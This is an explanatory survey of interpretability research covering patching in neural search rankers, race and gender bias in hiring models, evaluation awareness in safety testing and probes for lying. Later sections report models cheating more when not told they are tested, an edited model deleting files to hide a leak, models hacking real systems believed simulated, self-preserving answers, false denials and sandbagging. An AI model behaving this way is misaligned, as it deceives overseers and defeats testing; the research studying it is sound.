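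TAS-B has six layers with twelve attention heads each. It processes the query and the document separately and turns each into one list of numbers. The document's list comes from the *CLS token*, a special token at the start of the document. The score is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The heads have no access to the query while TAS-B processes a document, so a head might detect that "snowfall" occurs twice in the document but cannot detect whether the query contains the word.

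Chen and colleagues used two versions of a document, one with an extra query word and one with filler. They patched activations from the first version into the second and measured how far the second version's score moved toward the first's.

Patching by layer and token showed that the information was at the query word in the early layers and moved to the CLS token in the last two, as expected when the score depends on that token. Patching the outputs of whole attention layers had no strong effect. When the 72 heads were patched individually, heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out (the first number is the layer, counted from zero, and the second is the head). Copying these four recovered more than the full rise in the score.

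Heads 0.9 and 1.6 behave like repetition detectors, since in both the added word attends mainly to earlier copies of itself. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that heads 2.3 and 3.8, which do not behave this way, combine the repetition signal with other information about the document. Performance dropped considerably when they ablated the four heads, whether with zeros or with averages.

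The effect was strong for the top tenth of each query's documents and almost absent for the bottom tenth, although every document in both groups contained a query word. The heads seem to amplify a document's existing relevance rather than create it. When the researchers replaced every occurrence of the query word instead of adding a copy, they found no important heads.

### One patching score for two opposite results

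All of these findings rest on the impact measure from the first section, which is the patch's effect on a document's score divided by the extra query word's effect. Suppose a document scores 100 with the filler and 104 with the extra word, and copying one head's activation into the filler version raises the score to 103. The patch reproduces three of the four points, so its impact is 0.75.

Now suppose that the extra word lowers the score from 104 to 100, which violates TFC1, and that copying the activation lowers it from 104 to 101.

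| | Filler | Extra query word | Filler, patched | Patching impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 holds | 100 | 104 | 103 | $(103-100)/(104-100) = 0.75$ |
| TFC1 fails | 104 | 100 | 101 | $(101-104)/(100-104) = 0.75$ |

In the second case the numerator and the denominator are both negative, so the signs cancel. The result is the same even though the head raised the score by three points in one document and lowered it by three in the other. The formula measures how much of a change a head accounts for, regardless of whether the change went in the direction the axiom requires, so a model can produce a heat map full of high values and still violate TFC1 on every pair.

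Chen and colleagues interpret a value of 1 as full recovery of the better document's performance. They chose which run to copy from by the order the axiom predicts, so this interpretation is correct only if the document that should score higher actually does.

The impact is also hard to interpret when the extra word barely changes the score. If the extra word raises a score from 100 to 100.02 and a patch raises it from 100 to 100.5, the impact is 25. If the extra word instead lowers the score to 99.98 and the patch still raises it to 100.5, the impact is −25. The average over the two documents is zero, even though the patch raised both scores by half a point. Savolainen and colleagues found such mixtures of positive and negative values hard to interpret when they tried data on which TAS-B did not reliably follow the axiom, and they call for a more adaptive metric. A simpler precaution is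 to report the changes from the extra word and the patch separately, or at least to group the pairs by whether the extra word raised or lowered the score before averaging.

### What changed when others repeated the work

van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found a mistake in the original code. The paper described the filler correctly, but the program put it somewhere else in the document. When the filler and the query word are in different places, the two versions differ at two points instead of one, and the tokens between those points no longer line up. Patching copies activations position by position, so it matters a great deal that they do.

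With the filler in the right place, three heads (0.9, 1.6 and 2.3) stood out instead of four. In the original results, earlier copies of the query word carried much of the effect, and Chen and colleagues proposed that the model keeps most of its information about repetition in the first copy. In the corrected results, the added word mattered more, though the earlier copies still had some influence.

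The correction also helped explain why the replacement experiment had found no heads. Van Marken and Petcu counted only 1,837 replacements, in about a tenth of the documents. In many of the remaining pairs the two documents were identical, so the denominator was zero or close to it. This is probably a better explanation than the one about amplifying existing relevance. Van Marken and Petcu left the experiment out.

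Savolainen and colleagues recovered all four of the original heads when the query word was at the end of the document. But they used the original team's finished dataset, so this agreement tests the patching and not how the pairs were made. When the word was at the start, the values for most heads were close to zero, and three of the original four had the lowest values. Van Marken and Petcu saw the same reversal with their corrected pairs, where copying heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 moved the score the wrong way.

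TFC1 does not cover where a word occurs, because it was written for formulas that ignore word order. TAS-B takes word order into account, and for some queries the score fell steadily as Chen and colleagues moved the inserted word from the beginning of a document toward the end. They suspect that this comes from training documents that began with their titles. The heads account for the effect of a word added at the end, so an auditor who wanted to know how TAS-B handles a repeated word in a title would need a different explanation.

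The heads did not carry over to other languages either. With Spanish and Chinese versions of the data, Savolainen and colleagues again saw the information start on the query word and move to the CLS token, but no individual head had a large effect. TAS-B was trained in English, so it may process other languages differently.

Their work on LNC1 shows a more general difficulty. Patching requires the score to change, but a model whose score never changed would satisfy LNC1 perfectly. The doubled documents mentioned in the first section, which they padded with copies of the word "guantanamo", reliably lowered the score, but the axiom concerns only a single extra word. The effect appeared only at the CLS token in the later layers. When the extra words were at the end, nearly every head contributed a little.

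For TFC2, van Marken and Petcu added the query word $K$ times and then once more, for each $K$ from 1 to 10. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 mostly raised the score, while heads 1.0 and 1.9 strongly lowered it. As $K$ grew, the size of these effects in the top-ranked documents followed a flattening curve. Van Marken and Petcu take this as a sign that the heads implement diminishing gains.

That curve alone is weak evidence about TFC2, because the axiom concerns scores and the curve shows patching impacts. Each impact is divided by the gain in score from one more copy of the word, and that gain shrinks as $K$ grows. If a head always adds 0.5 to the score, its impact is 0.25 when another copy adds 2 points and 0.5 when another copy adds only 1 point. The impact doubles although the head is doing the same thing. The scores themselves are better evidence, and they show gains that become very small by the tenth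 copy.

### A ranking formula inside another model

*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) goes beyond listing heads and studies what a model called MiniLM computes with them. MiniLM is a *cross-encoder*, which processes the query and the document together, so its heads can compare query words directly with document words.

The researchers used *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching measures everything that follows from a changed activation, while path patching changes only what one part of the model sends directly to another. The researchers replaced the sender's output, kept all other parts at their original values, and recorded what the receiver would then compute. They then ran the model again with only the receiver's value changed. By repeating this backward from the final score, they could trace a chain of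 parts.

The chain found in the model resembles BM25. Thirteen *matching heads* in the early and middle layers attend from each query word to the same word in the document, and more weakly to words with similar meanings. The total attention works as a soft count of occurrences. The first mention of a word raises it sharply and later mentions raise it less, much as TFC2 requires. Four heads near the end (10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10) collect these counts, and three of them attend more to rarer query words.

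The model stores the rarity of each word in its embedding table, which turns words into numbers at the start of processing. The strongest single pattern in that table has a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency (IDF), a standard measure of word rarity. Lu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this stored rarity by editing one word's entry. For a query containing "computer" and "science", they compared a document that repeated only "computer" with one that repeated only "science". Raising the stored rarity of "computer" generally raised the score of the first document, except at some extreme settings.

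To test the whole account, the researchers fitted a simple weighted sum of the matching heads' counts, the stored rarities and the products of the two. On held-out data, its predictions had a 0.82 correlation with MiniLM's scores, compared with 0.42 for ordinary BM25. On queries from twelve collections, the median correlation was 0.84. However, the sum was worse than both MiniLM and BM25 at putting relevant documents in the top ten.

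This adds a proposed formula, which the TAS-B studies lack. Researchers can work out which axioms a formula obeys and under what conditions, as Fang and colleagues did for BM25. If MiniLM computed exactly that sum, they could prove from the formula whether MiniLM satisfies TFC1.

But a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in the scores unexplained, and TFC1 concerns pairs of nearly identical documents. Suppose the formula predicts that one more "snowfall" adds 0.1 to the score. If the unexplained part of the score falls by 0.3 at the same time, the document with the extra word ranks lower, even though the formula predicts that it ranks higher. The errors on such similar documents may largely cancel, but Lu and colleagues measured the fit across many documents, not within matched pairs. They also say the formula might miss several things, including nonlinear effects and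 the parts of the model between the attention layers, which they did not examine.

The account is incomplete for LNC1. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences to a document, the matching heads' attention to it increased, but its score fell, as it should. Some later part of the model must correct for length, but the researchers did not identify it.

Other work supports the matching heads in MiniLM but gives less reason to expect the same design in other models. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) used a different method, estimating each head's importance from gradients. Eight of the ten most important heads they found in MiniLM were among the thirteen matching heads. Two larger cross-encoders also had heads that match words, but they assembled the final score differently. MiniLM also seemed to rely partly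 on signs that a document is *irrelevant*. Vast and colleagues could not fully explain this, and it has no obvious place in BM25. *MICE* (2026) redesigned several cross-encoders around these findings. The new design helped older BERT-like models on unfamiliar kinds of data but made models built on the newer ModernBERT worse, so those probably work differently.

### The axiom fails, and the search looked elsewhere

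The clearest evidence about TFC1 came from a count that van Marken and Petcu made before patching anything for TFC2. They compared the scores of the two documents in each pair. A second added copy of the query word lowered the score in about 8% of pairs. The rate was similar in the original pairs, which compared one added copy with none. It rose as they repeated the word, reaching 39% when they compared eleven copies with ten.

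A rate of 8% in 10,000 pairs would be around 800 violations, so TAS-B does not satisfy TFC1, at least in the version for queries of several words that these pairs test. Showing this does not require looking inside the model. The true rate for ordinary queries may well be higher, because these pairs came from the 100 queries with the largest average changes, which favors queries where the extra word clearly helps.

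A document ending in eleven copies of "snowfall" could be considered spam, which a good search engine ought to mark down, and van Marken and Petcu note that such text is unlike anything in the training data. This is some reason to give the 39% less weight, and whoever sets the requirement should decide whether documents stuffed with repeated words belong in the domain. The concern applies much less to the 8%, which already appears with a single added word.

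After counting the pairs that violated TFC1, van Marken and Petcu removed them from the TFC2 results. This was reasonable for finding a mechanism, because TFC2 presupposes TFC1 and removing the pairs made the results much less noisy. It also left only pairs on which TAS-B satisfied TFC1. Chen and colleagues had made a milder selection by keeping the queries with the largest changes. Lu and colleagues used the same 100 queries, so their work has the same selection.

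The heads therefore explain how TAS-B raises a document's score when it does so, but they don't explain the 8%. The search that found them would have given much the same result if the rate had been 2% or 30%. Someone who saw only the heat maps could easily conclude that part of the model enforces TFC1.

A good next experiment would be to patch the discarded pairs separately and report how many points the score moves and in which direction. If heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 still push the score up on those pairs, then something else is outweighing them, and heads 1.0 and 1.9 would be the first to check because they pushed the score down in the TFC2 experiments. If the three heads push the score down, then they produce the violations as well as the compliance seen on most documents.

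## Invariance in hiring decisions and in safety tests

The searches inside TAS-B and MiniLM traced the rise in score from an extra query word. Invariance requires the answer to stay the same, so in a hiring model that satisfies it, patching has no change to trace and there may be no mechanism to find. But the reason the answers match still matters, because it affects whether they will keep matching when the prompt changes.

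### Three ways for a name to make no difference

A model might not represent the applicant's gender at all. It might represent gender but not use it in the decision. Or gender might raise the score along one path through the network and lower it along another, so the two effects cancel.

Take an invented model that scores applicants. Let $g$ be 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, and let $q$ be what the rest of the résumé contributes. The switches $a$ and $b$ are 1 when a path is open and 0 when it is closed:

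$$\text{score} = q + 0.3\,a\,g - 0.3\,b\,g$$

With a bare prompt, both paths are active, and a résumé worth 0.5 scores 0.5 under either name. The company then adds a description of its culture, which happens to turn off the path that lowers the woman's score. She now scores 0.8, while the man still scores 0.5. No one could have predicted this from the bare-prompt scores, because a model that ignored gender would have produced the same ones.

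The auditor can distinguish the three models with internal tests. They train a probe for gender, then run the bare prompt with each name, copy activations from the run with the woman's name into the run with the man's, and record how much the score changes.

| Model | Probe for gender | Copy both paths | Copy the raising path only | Copy the lowering path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not represent gender | Guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
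| Represents gender, ignores it | Succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two effects cancel | Succeeds | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Copying a whole layer copies both paths at once, so the score doesn't change for any of the three models. Only path patching, which can copy one path at a time, reveals the cancellation. The auditor should record the raw change in the score, because the usual patching ratio would divide by zero.

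In a real network, the auditor doesn't know in advance where the paths run, and testing only some of them can lead the auditor to conclude that the network ignores gender when the paths' effects actually cancel out. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the network ignores gender, because the network may store gender in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Partial repairs are risky too, because an auditor who found and removed only the path that raises women's scores would create a gap of 0.3 against women in a model that had treated the two names equally.

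Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar cancellation in populations. He splits the difference in average outcome between two groups into three parts:

$$\text{difference} = \text{direct} - \text{indirect} - \text{spurious}$$

The direct effect goes directly from the attribute to the outcome. The indirect effect goes through something the attribute influences, such as work history, and the spurious effect comes from background factors correlated with the attribute. The formula has minus signs because it measures the last two effects in the opposite direction. If a model favors women's names but penalizes career gaps, which women have more often, men and women can end up with equal interview rates. Swapping the name on a fixed résumé would expose that case, because the career gap stays the same, but it would not expose the toy model,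 because both of its paths start from the name.

### Editing race and gender out of a hiring model

As in the toy case, the hiring bias that Karvonen and Marks found was nearly absent until the prompt became realistic. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and averaged the results over four instructions against discrimination, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a long statement on equity. When they added Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture to the prompt, the gap between Black and White applicants in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

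The pattern was hard to predict. Asking those three models to reason before answering removed the gap, and telling them to be highly selective brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the bias was about as large after they deleted that language.

The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Swapping the demographic details flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and the model didn't mention race or gender in any of its explanations. One résumé described a long career in military computing. The model accepted the applicant when the name was Tamika Williams, calling her skills transferable, but rejected him when the name was Todd Baker, citing his mostly government and military experience.

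The 63 flips cover more than half of the 111 résumés, but the interview rates differed by only 10 to 11 points because flips in opposite directions cancel out when calculating a rate. Some flips may also be due to chance variation between runs.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks moved activations to the midpoint between the groups, the edit described in the first section, along one direction for race and one for gender at every layer:

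$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the activation, $u$ is the direction with length 1, $\langle v,u\rangle$ is how far $v$ extends along it, and $b$ is the midpoint. If women's names average 4 along the gender direction and men's average 2, the midpoint is 3. The edit moves activations at 3.8 and 2.1 to 3, so later layers receive the same value along that direction for both. The directions came from a separate set of short, machine-written scenarios, so the résumés tested whether the edit carries over to new text.

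The edit did carry over, and the remaining gap across four open models was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the résumé gave no name and indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni network (Howard or Morehouse for Black applicants, Georgetown or Emory for White ones). An earlier attempt by other researchers had removed only about half the bias in two smaller models and generalized poorly between prompt templates.

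The costs varied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU, before and after | Applicants accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

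Correcting bias can't fully explain the rise in acceptance for Gemma-3 12B, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. Raising the less favored group to the level of the other closes a 12-point gap and lifts the average by 6 points. Doing this for both race and gender would lift the average by at most 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient for some reason unrelated to treating the groups alike. Either the edited directions carried more than race and gender, or the edit produced unusual activations that disrupted later layers.

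The edit shows that under realistic prompts these models represent race and gender and that their decisions depend on them. Because it acts on every path at once, it can't show whether the models were ignoring the attributes under bare prompts or whether two effects were canceling. Karvonen and Marks looked for early signs of bias with *sparse autoencoders*, which split activations into many separate features that people can label. Models with more race and gender features affecting the bare-prompt decision seemed to become more biased later. When the models reasoned in writing, these features were also clearer at about 70% of the network's depth than when traced back from the final answer, as if later layers suppressed them. Evidence of this kind would distinguish ignoring from canceling, but they had few models and many choices in the analysis, and drew no firm conclusion. Attempts to predict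 which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

### Training a model to be invariant

An edit has to be applied every time the model runs. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead tried to train the model to have what they call *counterfactual invariance*, in this case to race and gender.

They began by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. The resulting model was nearly invariant but unhelpful. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a second network, the *reward model*, scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew, partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White or male person.

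Demir and colleagues tried several ways to counter this with pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. One penalizes the difference between the average rewards $\mu$ and $\mu'$ of the answers to the two prompts:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

The reward model's bias distorts this comparison. Suppose it gives the same answer 5 points under the man's prompt and 4 under the woman's. The formula then gives a gap of 1 although the answers are identical, and training pushes them apart. Demir and colleagues therefore swapped the gendered words in each answer and scored both sets of answers under the same prompt. In the example, both answers get 4 under the woman's prompt and 5 under the man's, so the gap is zero.

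Three language models acting as judges gave this version the best scores for even-handedness. All the methods slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it or returned the model to its original level. Some also met their training target in unhelpful ways. One method matched the next-word probabilities for the two prompts. It did well on yes-or-no tests but badly on open-ended answers, which began alike, picked up short demographic phrases and then diverged. Another averaged the rewards under both prompts, and the model learned to add whole paragraphs of unrequested text about demographics.

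Even the best objective compares averages, so a model that favored women in half its answers and men in the other half might incur no penalty. Because the objective is applied only to outputs, it also rewards a model equally whether the model ignores the attribute or the attribute has internal effects that cancel out. An auditor would still need the path-by-path test to find out which of the two the training had produced.

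### When the attribute should matter

A man and a woman who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different answers, so a model should not be invariant to gender in every prompt. Demir and colleagues sorted about 2,500 prompt pairs into three kinds: the answers should match, the correct answer depends on the attribute, or either is acceptable. When they trained on a mixture and applied the penalty only to the pairs that should match, the answers that needed the demographic information did not get worse.

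Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose stating the requirement in terms of causal paths. A model should block the paths that people judge unfair, such as an employer's direct response to gender, and keep those with a good reason, such as a disease risk that differs by sex. This approach, which they call *selective invariance*, makes the requirement more exact, but a causal diagram can't show which paths are fair. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on contestable judgments.

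In the college test, Karvonen and Marks note that a college may signal prestige, region or academic focus as well as race. An employer might be entitled to consider academic focus, and an edit that removes whatever lies along the race direction could remove some of that information too. Their edit is easier to defend for names, because an applicant's name is irrelevant to the work.

### Swapping part of a paraphrase

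Wording is another feature that should often make no difference. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that stays the same when a sentence is reworded. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with different meanings. In one group, the original was "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase was "Which language holds official status in France?", and a sentence with a different meaning was a question about France's currency.

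For each group they searched for directions $v$ along which activations vary a lot when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{meaning}}\,v}{v^\top S_{\text{wording}}\,v}$$

The numerator is the variation along $v$ across changes of meaning, and the denominator is the variation across paraphrases. The directions with the largest ratios make up what they call the invariant part of the activation. In nine language models, they replaced this part of the original sentence's activation with the same part from another sentence and left the rest alone. They then measured the change in next-word probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same.

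The shift was 0.03 to 0.05 when the donor was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it was a related sentence with a different meaning, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it was a sentence from another group. The larger shifts show that the models use the information in this part, since changing it alone changes the output.

The small shift for paraphrases is much weaker evidence. The search chose directions along which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping them makes only a small edit to the activation. If the original has the value 2.0 along such a direction, a paraphrase might have 2.1 and an unrelated question 5.0. An edit of 0.1 will usually have less effect than an edit of 3.0, whatever the direction encodes. Dasgupta and colleagues tested on paraphrases they had not used in the search, which guards against fitting the quirks of particular sentences. But the method is meant to find directions along which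 new paraphrases also barely differ, so those edits would be small too. A fairer comparison would use edits of equal size along these directions and along others.

They also swapped the remaining part, which should carry only wording. The output changed noticeably even when the donor was a paraphrase, and by a comparable amount when the donor's meaning differed, so this part also affects the models' output. Dasgupta and colleagues think it still carries some meaning. It may also be that when a sentence is reworded, differences in one part partly offset differences in the other, as in the toy hiring model. One could test this by swapping each part separately, then both together, and comparing the three shifts in output.

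### Acting the same in a test

Developers test whether a model will delete evidence or sabotage research, for example, before they release it. The results are a guide to its later conduct only if it acts the same when it doesn't think it is in a test. For a scenario $x$, the requirement is

$$P(\text{misbehaves} \mid x, \text{takes it for a test}) \approx P(\text{misbehaves} \mid x, \text{takes it for real})$$

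cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks for it in similar terms. The problem already affects testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts how an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

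The simplest check uses input pairs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, since the experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, chosen because it had been the most informative in earlier work. Still, the large drop for Fable 5.2 is good evidence of a violation of invariance, and the test required no access to the model's activations.

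It is harder to make a model believe that a test is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

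A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. If both effects are present, they could cancel on one set of tests, so that the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test. That result would not reliably predict its behavior in a setting where only one effect operates.

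### Suppressing the signs of test awareness

A developer can also edit the model instead of persuading it. The most detailed published account is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, released with the model in September 2025. Anthropic chose fourteen directions that might represent the idea of a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Researchers steered the model away from each direction at every token and measured its behavior.

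Three sets of tests gave different results. The honeypots are scenarios in which the model could misbehave and apparently get away with it.

| Test | Unedited model mentions a test | Misbehavior, unedited | Highest misbehavior, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypot set had 100 prompts, so the highest rate is eight or nine cases, and most directions produced zero to five. The sabotage set had 50, so "a few percent" can be a single case, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests without any edit. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on recognizing tests.

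In one honeypot, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students, a compliance scan is about to reveal this, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without a record. The unedited model refused without mentioning a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model completed its routine tasks, then deleted the files. This suggests that unexpressed awareness of being tested can affect what the model does. But the edited model didn't reason about the deletion at all, whereas Claude usually does when it misbehaves without an edit. Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may have degraded the model's reasoning, or put it into a mode where it takes every available action without considering the ethics.

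### Did the edit change something else?

To check whether any strong change to the activations makes a model behave worse, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with the same strength. Mentions of testing fell by less, and none of the ten caused any misaligned actions on the honeypots. In longer simulated conversations run by another model, the strongest effects were also clearly larger than those of random features.

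The random controls matched the strength of the ten chosen features but not that of the four directions made from prompts, which varied in length. The controls are therefore less informative about the file-deletion example, which used one of those four directions. Anthropic also tuned the strength by trial and error to get a large effect without garbled output.

Comparison with random directions doesn't rule out the possibility that a chosen direction might combine the idea of a test with something about good conduct. Suppressing it would then weaken the model's ethics directly, and the rise in misbehavior would have nothing to do with whether the model thought it was in a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts never mention good or bad behavior and the features don't seem to encode ethics. That argument is reasonable for the contrast between "fictional" and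 "real", but less convincing for a feature labeled "Rationalism and AI safety", since text about AI safety is largely about how an AI ought to behave.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20b, steering with features related to flattery raised test awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A direction with one label can evidently change behavior that seems to fit another label. A better control would suppress meaningful directions of equal strength that relate to caution, honesty or suspicion but not testing, and check whether misbehavior rises as much.

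A null result can also mislead. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B hardly changed its rate of self-preserving answers, which alone would suggest invariance, but raising awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model had mentioned testing in only 0.8% of answers before the edit, so there was probably little awareness to suppress. Such experiments should therefore test both directions. A null result may also mean that the edit was too weak, since in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* a line in the prompt changed the marker more than any steering vector did.

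### Results from 2026

Later Claude models show a narrower effect. In February 2026, suppressing test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to Anthropic's report as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the online summary *Evaluation Awareness* gives much the same result, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. A model that represents this difference can be invariant only if the difference doesn't affect its behavior or has effects that cancel out.

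In November, Anthropic published a different kind of figure for Mythos 5.2: the share of audit conversations in which the model was judged to have treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Another model made this judgment from readings of Mythos's activations. The share was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. It also relies on a judgment about what influenced the model. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and rerunning the same conversations would measure that influence.

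The Opus 4.6 result also has an innocent explanation, which Anthropic raised. Thinking "this might be a test" may be part of how the model recognizes attempted misuse, and it may do the same with real users. In that case, suppressing the thought removes a defense the model would have in deployment, and the experiment overstates how much worse it behaves there. thezvi says this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to take misuse attempts from real traffic, check whether the same directions are active, and rerun the attempts with those directions suppressed. If the directions are active and suppressing them makes the model more cooperative, the defense also works outside tests. If they are mostly inactive, the model lacks that protection with real users, and the edited model better predicts how the model will behave with them.

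## Honesty and the labels used to find it

Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions by comparing groups of labeled examples. Researchers look for honesty in a similar way. They collect honest and dishonest examples, train a probe to separate them, and test it on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. But these examples are harder to label, because calling a statement a lie requires knowing what the model represents as true.

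### Training a probe on instructions to lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the standard recipe in 2025. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, researchers give the model either the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They then insert the same simple factual statement as the model's reply under both instructions, and train a linear probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe is trained on activations from fragments such as "The blue whale is the", which are not yet true or false.

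These probes worked well on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives their AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. But the probes were also known to flag some honest replies, fiction and harmless role-play as deceptive.

The training label records the instruction, not whether the model lied. A true statement about whales counts as a dishonest case if it follows the deceptive instruction. Jayabahu works out how often such a label would be right about a model's own answers. If the model lies at a rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ under the honest instruction and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ under the other, and both are equally common, then

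$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

Suppose a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 75% of the time when told to deceive. If the two instructions are used equally often, labels based on the instructions match the model's behavior 85% of the time, so 15% of the labels are wrong.

AUROC also leaves out the score at which a monitor should raise an alarm, which matters in use. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open models, sets this cutoff so that a probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) applied the cutoff to a probe trained on instruction pairs in Llama 3.3 70B. The lies were mostly false denials, in which the model said it did not know the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests had shown that it did. The probe had an AUROC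 of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies. This can happen if the lies score around 0.3 and honest answers to the same kind of question score around 0.1, so that the ranking is nearly perfect, but the cutoff taken from replies to ordinary instructions is 0.9, which none of the lies reach.

### What makes an example a lie

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, label the statement instead of the instruction. They set aside the intent to deceive and look only for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements the model takes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model takes to be true:

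- *Context*: something earlier in the conversation clearly established the fact. For example, a tool reported that a test failed, and the model then says it passed.
- *Neutral questioning*: the model gives one answer under pressure and the opposite answer once the pressure is removed.
- *Training*: the model did well on training text that it could only have predicted by absorbing the fact.

Evidence from context is by far the easiest to use, because the conversation alone determines the label and researchers can reuse the example with any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations of this sort in 28 families. Many end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "No" is honest after a lie and dishonest after a truthful answer, so neither the word nor the presence of an earlier lie is enough to determine the label. The team estimates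 that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Most of the conversations are artificial, and other models wrote nearly all of the text.

They then tested the probes on lies that no one could identify from the conversation alone. Two specially trained models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. A probe that combines many layers and tokens separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. Both models' denials had the same wording, so wording cannot explain the result. But the activations came from two differently trained models, so a difference other than lying might have contributed.

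### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The success of a probe on one kind of falsehood may say little about others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with true and false statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
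| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

In Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and a probe trained on any one of the five kinds also worked well on the other four. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study from the year before, similarly reports that truth probes generalize to a high degree.

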